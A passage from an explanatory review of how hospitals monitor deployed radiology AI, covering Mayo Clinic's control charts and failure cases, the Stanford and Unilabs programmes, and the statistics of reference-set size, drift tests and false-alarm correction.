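*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a related use of risk-adjusted charts that avoids part of this problem. Clinicians audit a random sample of cases, and the chart tracks how often they disagree with an AI "judge" that grades another AI's work. A rise in disagreement may come from the judge, the system it grades or the mix of cases, so an alarm should lead to a review of all three. For an X-ray model, a similar audit would work best if radiologists read the sampled scans before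 seeing the AI's answer.

### What should happen after an alarm

MHRA's report calls the lack of clear methods for setting thresholds an unresolved challenge. At a March 2025 workshop on FAMOS, summarised in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), participants suggested a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, with each hospital setting its own. They also warned that the dashboard cannot determine whether an error has occurred, and that changes in particular groups of patients could go unnoticed because demographic data are often incomplete.

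A cumulative sum works well with two thresholds because the same total can be checked against both. For the finding with a 10% expected rate, crossing 3.4 could prompt a look at the recent scans, and crossing 7.3 could prompt a formal audit. If the odds doubled, both alarms would sound within two days at 200 scans a day.

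## Mayo Clinic: weekly checks on 17 algorithms

Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors algorithms that its staff use every day, whereas FAMOS ran on old scans and its results did not affect patient care. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how one radiology team looks after 17 algorithms that Mayo developed itself and has released since 2019. The team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Before that, it often heard about missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

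Twelve of the 17 algorithms trace the outline of an organ, bone or blood vessel (segmentation), and some of those also calculate its volume. The other five process images, for example by removing noise from CT scans. AUROC does not apply to an outline or a cleaned-up image, so Mayo has people review the output of every algorithm instead.

The 17 algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total. One of them, which measures body composition on CT scans, runs about 8,158 times a week and accounts for 78% of the total. The least used, which processes CT scans taken at several X-ray energies, runs about three times a week.

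### Daily, weekly and yearly checks

Every day, software emails IT staff when a job fails or uses too much memory. Anyone who sees a bad result can also file a ticket, which the system sorts by severity. Cook and colleagues separate technical failures, in which the algorithm produces no output, from algorithmic failures, in which it produces unusable output, such as an outline in the wrong place. Software can detect technical failures by itself, but a person usually has to notice algorithmic failures.

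Every week, the team looks at how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the scans have changed. It plots the counts on control charts and compares patients' demographics and the scanner settings with earlier data. For the comparisons it uses the K–S and chi-squared tests, as CheXstray's developers did, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the earlier distribution, Q the recent one and M their average, then

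JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no categories. If the share of back-to-front views falls from 80% to 60%, JSD is about 0.03. Unlike chi-squared, the formula still works when a new scanner model appears, because M is above zero for every category that occurs in either set.

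Each kind of check has its own source for the limit.

| Weekly check | What triggers a closer look | Where the limit comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of runs or clicks | A count outside the control limits | Counts from before the current calendar year |
| Scanner settings and demographics | A value outside the control limits | The data used to develop the algorithm |
| Categories, such as scanner model | Any value that has not occurred before | All earlier values |
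| Continuous values | Any value outside the earlier range | All earlier values |

The development data serve as the reference set, and the team extends the limits when an algorithm performs adequately on new settings or patients. A hospital that buys its AI would have to get the development data from the vendor or collect its own reference set.

The rule for new categories and out-of-range values works on a single scan, so it suits algorithms that seldom run, but it can produce many alerts for busy ones. If nothing has changed, each continuous field in the next scan has a 2/(n + 1) probability of falling outside the range of n earlier scans. With 1,000 earlier scans and a fixed range, the body composition algorithm would cause about 16 false alerts a week per field, and an algorithm that runs three times a week would cause one every three years. Like any check on single scans, the rule also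 misses a gradual shift inside the old range.

For four of the algorithms, radiologists review the output in ROCKET, Mayo's own image viewer, where they can accept it, send it for rework or reject it. Accepting sends the result to the hospital's image archive, and the radiologist can then add the measurements to the report. Rework sends the scan to imaging specialists, who correct the outline. Most rejected scans are too noisy to measure. Because the clicks determine what happens to the result, radiologists have more reason to click correctly than if the buttons only collected opinions. But they can also read a result and use it without clicking, so the clicks undercount use.

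Other measures of use are also inaccurate. Run counts overstate use because the system processes every scan that fits its rules, whether or not anyone looks at the result. Two algorithms also have order counts, but an order produces no run if the radiologist planning the scan picks the wrong protocol, and the right protocol triggers a run even without an order. Counting mentions in radiology reports misses tools such as noise removal, which radiologists use without comment.

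Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm, asks its users for feedback and compares the scans that succeeded with those that failed. For three segmentation algorithms it also keeps the outlines that staff have corrected, and measures how well the algorithm's outline A matches the corrected outline B with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

If the algorithm outlines 100 millilitres of kidney, the corrected outline has 110 and they share 95, then Dice is 190/210, or 0.90. A value of 1 means the outlines are identical. This check comes closer than any other at Mayo to measuring accuracy against ground truth. But because the specialists start from the algorithm's outline, they may leave small errors in place, which would make Dice higher than it would be against an outline drawn from scratch.

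### Two algorithms that stopped running

Weekly counts for two algorithms dropped to zero. The team noticed both drops from the control charts and a weekly email that lists the counts.

The first algorithm maps nerve fibre pathways in the brain from MRI scans and normally runs about 29 times a week. Mayo's software decides which algorithm to run by reading DICOM metadata, including the series description, a short text label for each set of images. Someone had changed that label, so no scan matched the rule for running this algorithm any more. The MRI technologists explained the change when the team asked. IT staff then ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team updated the rule.

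The second algorithm outlines the prostate and nearby organs for planning radiotherapy. Scans were still arriving under the expected label, but a change in the technical architecture had stopped them from reaching the algorithm. The colleague who had asked for it pointed out that Mayo was using another model for the same purpose elsewhere, so the team retired this one.

Comparing scans with a reference set would not have revealed either fault, because there were no scans to compare. CheXstray would have skipped the empty windows and produced no score. At Mayo, the filter blocked scans that the algorithms should have received, whereas Soin and colleagues simulated a broken filter that let side views through to a frontal-view model.

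Each algorithm needs its own count. If the nerve pathway algorithm stops, the weekly total for all 17 falls by only 0.3%.

Weekly counts detect a complete stop more reliably than a partial one. A standard chart for counts sets its limits three standard deviations from the mean, and the standard deviation is about the square root of the mean. For 29 runs a week, the limits are roughly 13 and 45. If a new label stopped only a third of the runs, the count would fall to 19, still within the limits. A cumulative sum chart would eventually detect the shortfall.

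Rarely used algorithms are even harder to monitor, and three of Mayo's run only three or four times a week. An algorithm that averages three runs a week will have none in about one week in twenty by chance, so staff would have to wait for a second or third empty week before suspecting a fault. A lower limit set three standard deviations below the mean would be negative, so no count could cross it.

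### Clicks on the wrong algorithm's results

The control chart for ROCKET clicks also revealed a user error. In one week, body composition results got many more clicks than expected, and many came from one new user. This person wanted the kidney stone algorithm's results but was also clicking on the body composition results because of the way ROCKET lists them.

Clicking the wrong result can put information into a patient's record that the radiologist did not mean to include. Cook and colleagues explained this to the user and improved their training material. They do not mention changing the list, although it had caused the confusion and could mislead another new user.

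The mistake was visible on the chart because the person who made it reviewed many scans. If someone who reviewed two scans a week had made the same mistake, it would have been indistinguishable from normal variation.

### A segmentation tool that failed on new scanners

The most disruptive fault was in an algorithm that outlines the carotid arteries and the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. Imaging specialists check its outlines and use them to make 3D pictures of the vessels. The median turnaround was 19 minutes when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed and the specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch.

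Jobs on large scans often ran for over an hour before they failed, so a specialist who waited for the result would have lost that hour in addition to the extra 25 minutes.

The specialists reported many of the failures in tickets, but each case looked different, and nobody could see a common cause. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%. An average hides a recent rise if it covers enough earlier months. In a hypothetical example, 30 months with 2% failures and one month with 20% average 2.6%. A chart of separate months would have shown the rise more clearly. At the algorithm's usual volume of about 690 scans a month and a normal failure rate of 2%, a monthly rate of 3.6% is already three standard deviations above normal.

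In the 2024 annual review, the team found that large images and thin slices were causing the failures. Many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which use a different type of detector from the scanners that had produced the development data. A chi-squared test confirmed the link between the new scanners and the failures, with a statistic of 2,800, but some scans from these machines worked. A scan with 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images and 0.2-millimetre slices would have ten times as much data as one with 512 × 512 pixel images and 0.5-millimetre slices, because it would have four times as many pixels per image and two and a half times as many images.

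The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a new model for both kinds of scanner. The new rules spared the specialists the wait. They also lower the failure rate without improving the algorithm, since the excluded scans still have to be outlined by hand. Scans from the new machines that fall within the limits still go to the algorithm, although their contrast differs from that of the development data. The technical failure rate cannot show whether the outlines on those scans are as accurate as before.

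An alert for new scanner models should in principle have flagged the photon-counting machines on the first day. Cook and colleagues describe no such alert in this case and credit the tickets and the annual review instead. An alert would have identified the scanner but not the cause, and excluding every scan from the new machines would have removed many that worked.

### Too few scans for a monthly distribution test

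Cook and colleagues group their results by the signal that led to each investigation: run counts, ROCKET clicks, technical failures or user feedback. Drift in the scans is not one of these signals. They used statistical tests to explain the vessel failures, but they report no problem that a distribution test found first.

This is weak evidence against such tests. Missing results and crashed jobs are easy to notice, but a gradual loss of accuracy may have gone unseen at Mayo because nothing in the programme would reliably reveal it. The article also doesn't report how many false alerts there were, so readers can't tell whether the tests raised few alerts or staff had learned to ignore them.

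The tests may also have found little because volume was low. The table shows the smallest K–S statistic that would be significant at the 5% level after 30 days, assuming the reference set is much larger than the 30-day sample.

| Algorithm | Runs a week | Runs in 30 days | Smallest significant K–S statistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-energy CT | 3 | 13 | 0.36 |
| Nerve pathways | 29 | 124 | 0.12 |
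| Circle of Willis and carotid arteries | 159 | 681 | 0.05 |
| Body composition | 8,158 | 34,963 | 0.01 |

For the multi-energy CT algorithm, the share of patients under 60 would have to change by 36 percentage points in a month for the test to detect it. For the body composition algorithm, a change of one percentage point would be statistically significant even if it made no difference to the results. Seven of the 17 algorithms have fewer than 150 runs in 30 days, CheXstray's minimum for a window.

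Mayo's simpler checks are the better choice for these seven because a new scanner model triggers an alert on the first scan and a person reviews every result.

### Stanford and Unilabs

Stanford Health Care monitors three aspects of its AI systems, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*: system integrity (is the software running, and has a change elsewhere in the hospital's IT broken it?), performance (is it still accurate as care changes?) and impact (do clinicians and patients still benefit?). Mayo's routing faults would come under system integrity, and a duplicate prostate model under impact. Each system has a plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. Naming the responsible person in advance addresses a gap in the research on CheXstray and MMC+, which deals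 mostly with how to compute a score. The method covers both generative AI and traditional models. Keyes and colleagues warn that the effort and cost may be too much for hospitals with limited resources, and that departments may disagree about what success means. Chow and colleagues suggest that small hospitals share resources through regional imaging networks.

Unilabs, a European diagnostics company, monitors AI across many hospitals at once. Its telemedicine business, TMC, uses AI for tasks such as finding urgent cases, blood clots in the lungs and lung nodules. Luis and colleagues describe the Unilabs programme, which Dean and colleagues published in 2025, as covering both technical reliability and how readers interact with the tools. Balci's *How to Monitor AI in Radiology* summarises a March 2026 webinar by Geraldine Dean, who leads Unilabs' clinical AI work. The summary appeared on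 the website of deepc, which sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial purpose. Dean's team oversees 15 AI tools used by more than 1,000 people in seven countries. It checks whether results arrive on time, whether accuracy is stable and whether radiologists use the tools as intended.

Dean's team also tested the agree-disagree button on a set of scans where the radiologists and the AI were known to agree every time, but the clicks showed only 70% agreement. If radiologists wrongly click "disagree" on 30% of the cases where they agree, a real fall in agreement from 95% to 90% would lower the button's figure by 3.5 points, from 66.5% to 63%. The agreement rates of about 70% in the FAMOS study may be partly due to this error.

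In a study of 1,000 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, the Unilabs team had a language model read the AI's results and the radiologists' reports. The model's figures were closer to the judgement of four independent radiologists than the button's were. The team also compared a language model with human reviewers on 100,000 cases from a brain imaging tool that reports over 100 findings per case. The language model finished in three days, while the reviewers were still working on day 64.

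## How many reference images a monitor needs

A reference set has four uses, which need very different numbers of images: establishing how accurate the model was, describing the usual mix of scans, learning how much that mix varies from month to month, and drawing random samples to compare with each detection window. Only the measurement of accuracy needs labels. A hospital that takes 40 chest X-rays a day could collect 400 reference images in ten days, 4,000 in just over three months, or 15,000 in just over a year. With a 30-day window of 1,200 scans, it would do well to keep a full year of scans and label about 400 of them, half with the finding and half without.

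### Measuring the model's accuracy

An AUROC measured on a reference set is an estimate, and its error depends mainly on how many of the scans show the finding. Hanley and McNeil published the usual formula for the standard error (SE) in 1982. If A is the AUROC, P the number of scans with the finding and N the number without, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N),

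where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that the model scores two random scans with the finding above one without it, and Q₂ the chance that it scores one scan with the finding above two without it. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × SE.

Suppose the measured AUROC is 0.85 and 5% of patients have the finding. A random sample of 400 scans would then include about 20 with the finding. The standard error would be 0.055 and the margin of error ±0.11, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.96.

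| Labelled reference images | Images with the finding | Margin of error of the AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 at random | 20 | ±0.11 |
| 4,000 at random | 200 | ±0.03 |
| 15,000 at random | 750 | ±0.02 |
| 400, half of them with the finding | 200 | ±0.04 |

A set of 400 images, half of which show the finding, is almost as informative as 4,000 random ones, because both sets contain 200 positive scans. At a minute per image, labelling the smaller set takes about 7 hours instead of 67. The hospital can find likely positives by searching old radiology reports, but it should pick at random from all the matches. If it took only the reports with the clearest wording, it would leave out subtle cases, and the model would look better than it is. Even with random selection, the set would lack cases that the radiologist missed.

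A set like this can't represent the usual mix of scans, because half of its patients have the finding instead of one in 20. The monitor also needs a larger, unselected reference set.

The error in the baseline also affects every later audit. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of formal statistical tests with known error rates. It cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-release surveillance plan. The paper's accuracy test raises an alarm only if the evidence shows that accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance the hospital chose in advance.

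Suppose the true AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.75, and the hospital audits 4,000 random recent scans. If the baseline came from 400 random images, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a fall only about half the time. If those 400 images were instead chosen to include 200 positives, the test would detect a fall about 97% of the time. Showing that the fall exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 is much harder. Even with 4,000 random scans in both the baseline and the audit, the test would show this only about 59% of the time.

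### Describing the usual mix of scans

For a continuous value such as age, the K–S statistic measures the largest gap between the reference set and the window. With n reference scans and m scans in the window, the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level is about

D = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

For the hospital's window of 1,200 scans, this gives the following limits.

| Reference images | Smallest significant gap |
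| --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.079 |
| 4,000 | 0.045 |
| 15,000 | 0.041 |
| Unlimited | 0.039 |

With 400 reference images, the share of patients under 60 would have to change by about eight percentage points to trigger an alarm. Using 4,000 images nearly halves that threshold, but using 15,000 lowers it only slightly more, because the window still has only 1,200 scans and varies by chance. Once the reference set is three or four times the size of the window, lengthening the window improves sensitivity more than adding reference images, though it also delays the alarm. These thresholds are optimistic, because the test detects a true change of exactly that size only about half the time.

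Comparing percentages is easier to plan for. To detect a change in a share from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a rise in front-to-back views from 20% to 40%, like the one at Massachusetts General, takes about 80 scans per group. The hospital with 40 X-rays a day collects that many in two days. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 scans per group, or 27 days. Trillium's image-based detector needed 4,000 scans per group to detect a change of about 20 percentage points in the share of men.

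The two groups do not have to be the same size, and a small reference set can be offset by a longer window, but only up to a point. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, gives a general rule for data that fall into categories. If D is the size of the drift, n the number of reference items, V₁ and V₂ the variability that the reference set and the window add to the estimate of D, and c = 1.96 + 0.84, then the window needs at least

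m = c² n V₂ / (n D² − c² V₁)

items. If n D² is no larger than c² V₁, there is no solution, so even an unlimited window would not be enough, and the hospital must first enlarge the reference set. The same reasoning applied to the comparison of percentages gives these window sizes for a change from 20% to 25%.

| Reference images | Scans needed in the window | Days at 40 scans a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
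| 400 | Not possible | Not possible |
| 600 | 3,600 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1,180 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 670 | 17 |
| 15,000 | 610 | 15 |

Ba's formula gives a minimum of about 2,100 reference images for this change, instead of about 500. The formula is for a test that measures the size of the drift using Kullback–Leibler divergence, and that test is weak when the drift is small. Ba recommends the G-test, a relative of the chi-squared test, for deciding only whether drift has occurred. For two categories, it gives nearly the same answer as comparing the percentages.

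Ba also warns that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing has changed. A "no drift" result means little unless the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest change that matters. With 400 reference images and a 1,200-scan window, the hospital would have a more than 40% chance of missing a rise in front-to-back views from 20% to 25%. With 4,000 reference images, that chance would fall to about 5%.

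The FAMOS study's target of 383 X-rays for each patient group, rounded up to 400, has a different purpose. Luis and colleagues used the formula for estimating a single percentage,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²,

with p = 0.5, which gives the largest possible n. A margin e of five percentage points gives 384, and a small correction for the limited number of scans in the archive brings this to 383. So 383 scans are enough to say that the model flags, for example, 50% of a group, give or take five points. The formula does not cover a comparison between two periods, and it has nothing to do with AUROC. If 5% of those 383 patients had a given finding, the AUROC for it would have a margin of about ±0.11.

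#### Errors in the reference set itself

Software sometimes treats the reference percentages as exact, although they come from a sample too. Ba discusses this for the population stability index (PSI), which many companies use to monitor data. With p_k and q_k the shares of category k in the reference set and the window,

PSI = Σ_k (p_k − q_k) × log(p_k / q_k).

With five categories and a reference set the same size as the window, treating the reference as exact raises the calculated false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. The rate is 13% when the reference set is three times the size of the window and 7% when it is ten times the size.

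A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.10 as little change, whatever the sample size. With five categories and only 100 scans in each set, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 about 29% of the time. With 4,000 reference images and a 1,200-scan window, a PSI of 0.010 is statistically significant, so the rule would ignore changes up to ten times larger than chance can easily explain. A hospital may want to ignore such changes if they don't affect the model, but the 0.10 cut-off was chosen without considering the model.

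#### Repeated patients and separate machines

All of these formulas, and the tests that Dolin and colleagues describe, assume that scans are independent. But inpatients often have several X-rays. The Massachusetts General data contain about 1.5 exams per patient, and the Trillium data about three images per patient. Additional scans of the same person add no information about the mix of men and women, and little about age. If the 1,200 scans in the window came from 800 patients, and the 15,000 in the reference set from 10,000, the smallest significant gap in age would be 0.050 instead of 0.041. For mammograms, which come four to an exam, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* used one exam per patient and kept the four images together when drawing samples, because splitting them up can cause extra false alarms.

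Hospitals with several machines or sites have to decide whether to split the reference set. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compares model outputs at each site with one of several references: the evaluation data from all sites, the evaluation data from that site alone, the first batch of predictions after deployment, or a mixture updated with recent data. The first batch is convenient, but comparing with it can't detect a problem that was there from the start. The mixture can hide slow drift, as can any reference that is updated with recent data.

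Testing each site or machine separately makes some changes easier to detect and others harder. Suppose a hospital has 15,000 reference images and its X-rays come equally from four machines. Each machine then has 3,750 reference images and 300 scans in the window, and the smallest significant gap doubles from 0.041 to 0.082. If the distribution of the model's scores shifts by 0.12 on one machine, the separate test detects it, but the combined test misses it because the shift across the hospital is only 0.03. If scores shift by 0.06 on all four machines, the combined test detects the change and the separate tests probably don't. A hospital that can handle the extra alarms could run both.

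### Learning how much the scans normally vary

A monitor such as MMC+ also needs a normal range for its distances, and the number of months in the reference set matters more for estimating that range than the number of images. A hospital that collected 15,000 images in a single month could describe that month precisely but would have no information about how months differ.

Overlapping windows add little information, so the table below counts only 30-day windows that don't overlap. If the monthly values are independent and normally distributed, each range in the table has a 95% chance of containing the true standard deviation.

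| Reference period | Separate windows | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 12 months | 12 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| 24 months | 24 | 0.8 to 1.4 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal should go off by chance in about one month in 700. With a year of data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be up to 1.7 times the estimate, and the alarm would then go off in about 4% of months. With three months of data, the true value could plausibly be up to 6.3 times the estimate, and the alarm would go off in almost a third of months.

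Three months also miss most of the seasons. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists recurring drift as a separate type, in which old distributions return, for instance with the seasons. A reference set from the summer would make every winter look like drift. An example from outside medicine shows how strong this effect can be. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested a detector on 45 fault-free batches of data, 15 at each of three levels of demand, using a reference from one of those levels. The detector raised no alarms on the 15 batches at that level and 29 on the other 30. These alarms were correct in that the data no longer resembled the reference, but counted as false alarms they give a rate of 64% across all 45 batches. In a hospital, staff would have to investigate each one either way.

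A reference set covering a full year fixes most of the seasonal mismatch, but it mixes all seasons, so an ordinary January will always look somewhat unusual against it. Its standard deviation also includes the seasonal swing, so a real problem in January has to be larger to stand out. Comparing each January with the previous one leaves only 1,200 reference images, which raises the smallest significant gap in age from 0.041 to 0.056. It also misses any problem that was already there the previous January. Merkow and colleagues suggest recalibrating to adapt to seasonal shifts, but this can also hide existing problems unless staff check the model's accuracy each time. For a hospital that takes 40 X-rays a day, the year-long set is simpler and probably good enough, as long as someone checks the curve's shape in its first winter.

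### Drawing samples as large as the window

The reference set must be at least twice the size of the window so that MMC+'s two random samples don't share scans. The software also sets one window aside while it learns the normal values, so it needs three windows' worth of scans in total. The hospital with 1,200 scans in 30 days would need 3,600.

The minimum number of reference images depends on the busiest window. If the hospital takes 60 X-rays a day during a bad flu season, the window grows to 1,800 scans and the minimum to 5,400. If the hospital uses a 90-day window to detect smaller changes, the window holds 3,600 scans and the minimum is 10,800, or nine months of X-rays.

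A larger reference set also reduces the bias in the published version of MMC+, which lets the two samples overlap. With 15,000 reference images and a window of 1,200, the samples would share 8% of their scans during monitoring, compared with about a third at Massachusetts General. While the software learns the normal values, they would share 9%, compared with about half at Massachusetts General.

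### Studies that varied the number of images

Few medical studies have varied the size of the reference set on its own. Kore and colleagues used either 500 or 4,000 images in both sets, so their result does not show which set limited detection. Statistical theory gives a rough answer. For distance tests such as MMD, as for the K–S statistic, chance variation depends on 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the sizes of the two sets. Two sets of 4,000 images are therefore about as sensitive as 15,000 reference images and 2,300 recent ones. At 40 scans a day, the larger reference set would cut the time needed to collect recent images from 100 days to 58, but even an unlimited reference set could not cut it below 50.

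*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* used a fixed reference set of 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal photographs or 1,000 mammography exams, and varied the amount of new data from 50 exams to 1,000 images. It concludes that with at most 2,000 reference images, 500 new ones are enough to detect shifts and identify their type with more than 80% accuracy. However, when the share of women and the prevalence of pneumonia changed together in the Spanish PadChest X-rays, the method identified the mixture correctly only 75% of the time, even with 1,000 new images.

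The same study suggests that the image encoder can matter more than the number of images. With self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, MMD detected 85% of changes in the proportion of men and women using only 250 new X-rays, and all of them using 1,000. With encoders trained on labelled images, it missed a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even in the larger samples. Trillium's detector used an autoencoder and needed 4,000 images in each set to detect a change of similar size. This comparison is rough, because the hospitals differ and the 85% is an average that includes larger changes. Still, a hospital whose monitor misses a known change should try another encoder before collecting months of additional scans.

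Identifying the type of shift reduces the number of reference images available for comparison. To check whether a change in prevalence explains the difference, the method estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference set to match it. If 2,000 reference images include 100 with pneumonia, and pneumonia rises from 5% to 20% of patients, a matched set without repeats can contain at most 500 images, 100 with pneumonia and 400 without. To identify the type of shift for a rare finding, a hospital therefore needs a reference set with many positive scans.

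Koch and colleagues varied the number of images used to train and test their detector, and found that the number needed depended heavily on the type of change. About 150 images from each period were enough to detect a switch to unreadable retinal photographs. Detecting a switch to only Latin American patients, who were already the majority, took about 2,000 training images, while detecting a switch to White patients took 100. With 1,000 training images, the detector caught a drop in image quality 14% of the time with 10 test images, 81% with 100, and every time with 500.

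Their best detector trains on both reference and recent images, and it needed 30,000 of each to detect a change in the mix of male and female patients. A hospital that takes 40 X-rays a day would need just over two years to collect the recent images, so this approach suits a manufacturer that pools data from many sites better than a single small hospital.

*Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) did vary the reference size alone, but for detecting AI-generated pictures. Its method compares each picture with a set of real photographs, using a version of MMD. Accuracy hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 reference images, and the researchers chose 3,000. This fits the K–S calculations, in which the smaller of the two sets limits sensitivity and enlarging the larger one further adds almost nothing.

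### Testing every month

A 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a test the hospital runs once. If the hospital runs an independent test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it tests 17 metadata fields separately every month, it runs 204 tests a year and should expect about ten false alarms.

The monthly tests are not fully independent because they all use the same reference set. With n reference images and m images per month, the correlation between two months' results is about m / (n + m), which is 0.75 with 400 reference images and 0.07 with 15,000. A small reference set that happens to contain unusually old patients will make the patients in every later month look too young. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one false alarm in the year below the 46% expected from independent tests, but a false alarm is likely to recur each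 month, and staff may take the repetition as confirmation.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% among the tests. With 12 tests a year, each test uses a significance level of about 0.4%. In the K–S formula, the factor 1.36 rises to 1.76, so with 15,000 reference images the smallest significant gap goes from 0.041 to 0.053. To detect a change in front-to-back views from 20% to 25% four times out of five, each group needs about 1,900 scans instead of 1,090.

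Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for testing many fields at once. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The software sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the kth smallest a limit of k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It flags every field up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit. Suppose five fields have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first four. Bonferroni would use a limit of 0.01 for every field and flag only two.

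Daily windows are a harder case, because neighbouring windows overlap. Dividing 5% by 365 would be far too strict, and treating the tests as 12 a year would be somewhat too lax. One solution is to simulate the whole process. Bhuniya, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics*, do this for a monitor that compares a fixed reference set with a moving window. Their software reduces each image to its outlines and measures the energy distance between the two sets,

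E = 2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within the reference set − average distance within the window.

For example, take two reference patients aged 50 and 60 and two recent ones aged 60 and 80. The average age difference between the sets is 15 years. Within the sets, it is 5 years for the reference patients and 10 for the recent ones, counting each patient's zero difference from themselves. The energy distance is twice the average between the sets minus the two averages within them, or 30 − 5 − 10 = 15. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

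To set the alarm limit, the software creates artificial normal images by adding noise to the reference images, runs the monitor on them with the same overlapping windows, and adjusts the limit until false alarms are about 100 windows apart on average. In tests, the actual averages ranged from 83 to 123 windows.

The reference sets in this study contained only five or seven images, but a hospital should not copy that number. The test images were computer-drawn shapes and a photograph of woven cloth with simulated defects, and medical imaging appears only as a possible use. All the normal images in a test showed the same object in the same position, so they differed only in noise, whereas chest X-rays show different people. The method of setting the alarm limit is more useful to a hospital than the sample size. With a window that moves forward once a day, an average of 100 windows between false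 alarms would mean three or four false alarms a year.

Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical methods that stay valid when many monitors run at once and staff keep checking the results. A small hospital can avoid much of the problem of repeated testing by choosing a few signals in advance and testing them once a month on windows that do not overlap. Testing at a 0.4% level instead of the uncorrected 5% cuts the chance of a false alarm from one signal over a year from 46% to 5%, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the share of front-to-back views rises from 20% to 25%. With 15,000 reference images and 1,200 scans in the month, the test would detect the rise about 84% of the time at the 0.4% level, compared with 97% at the 5% level.
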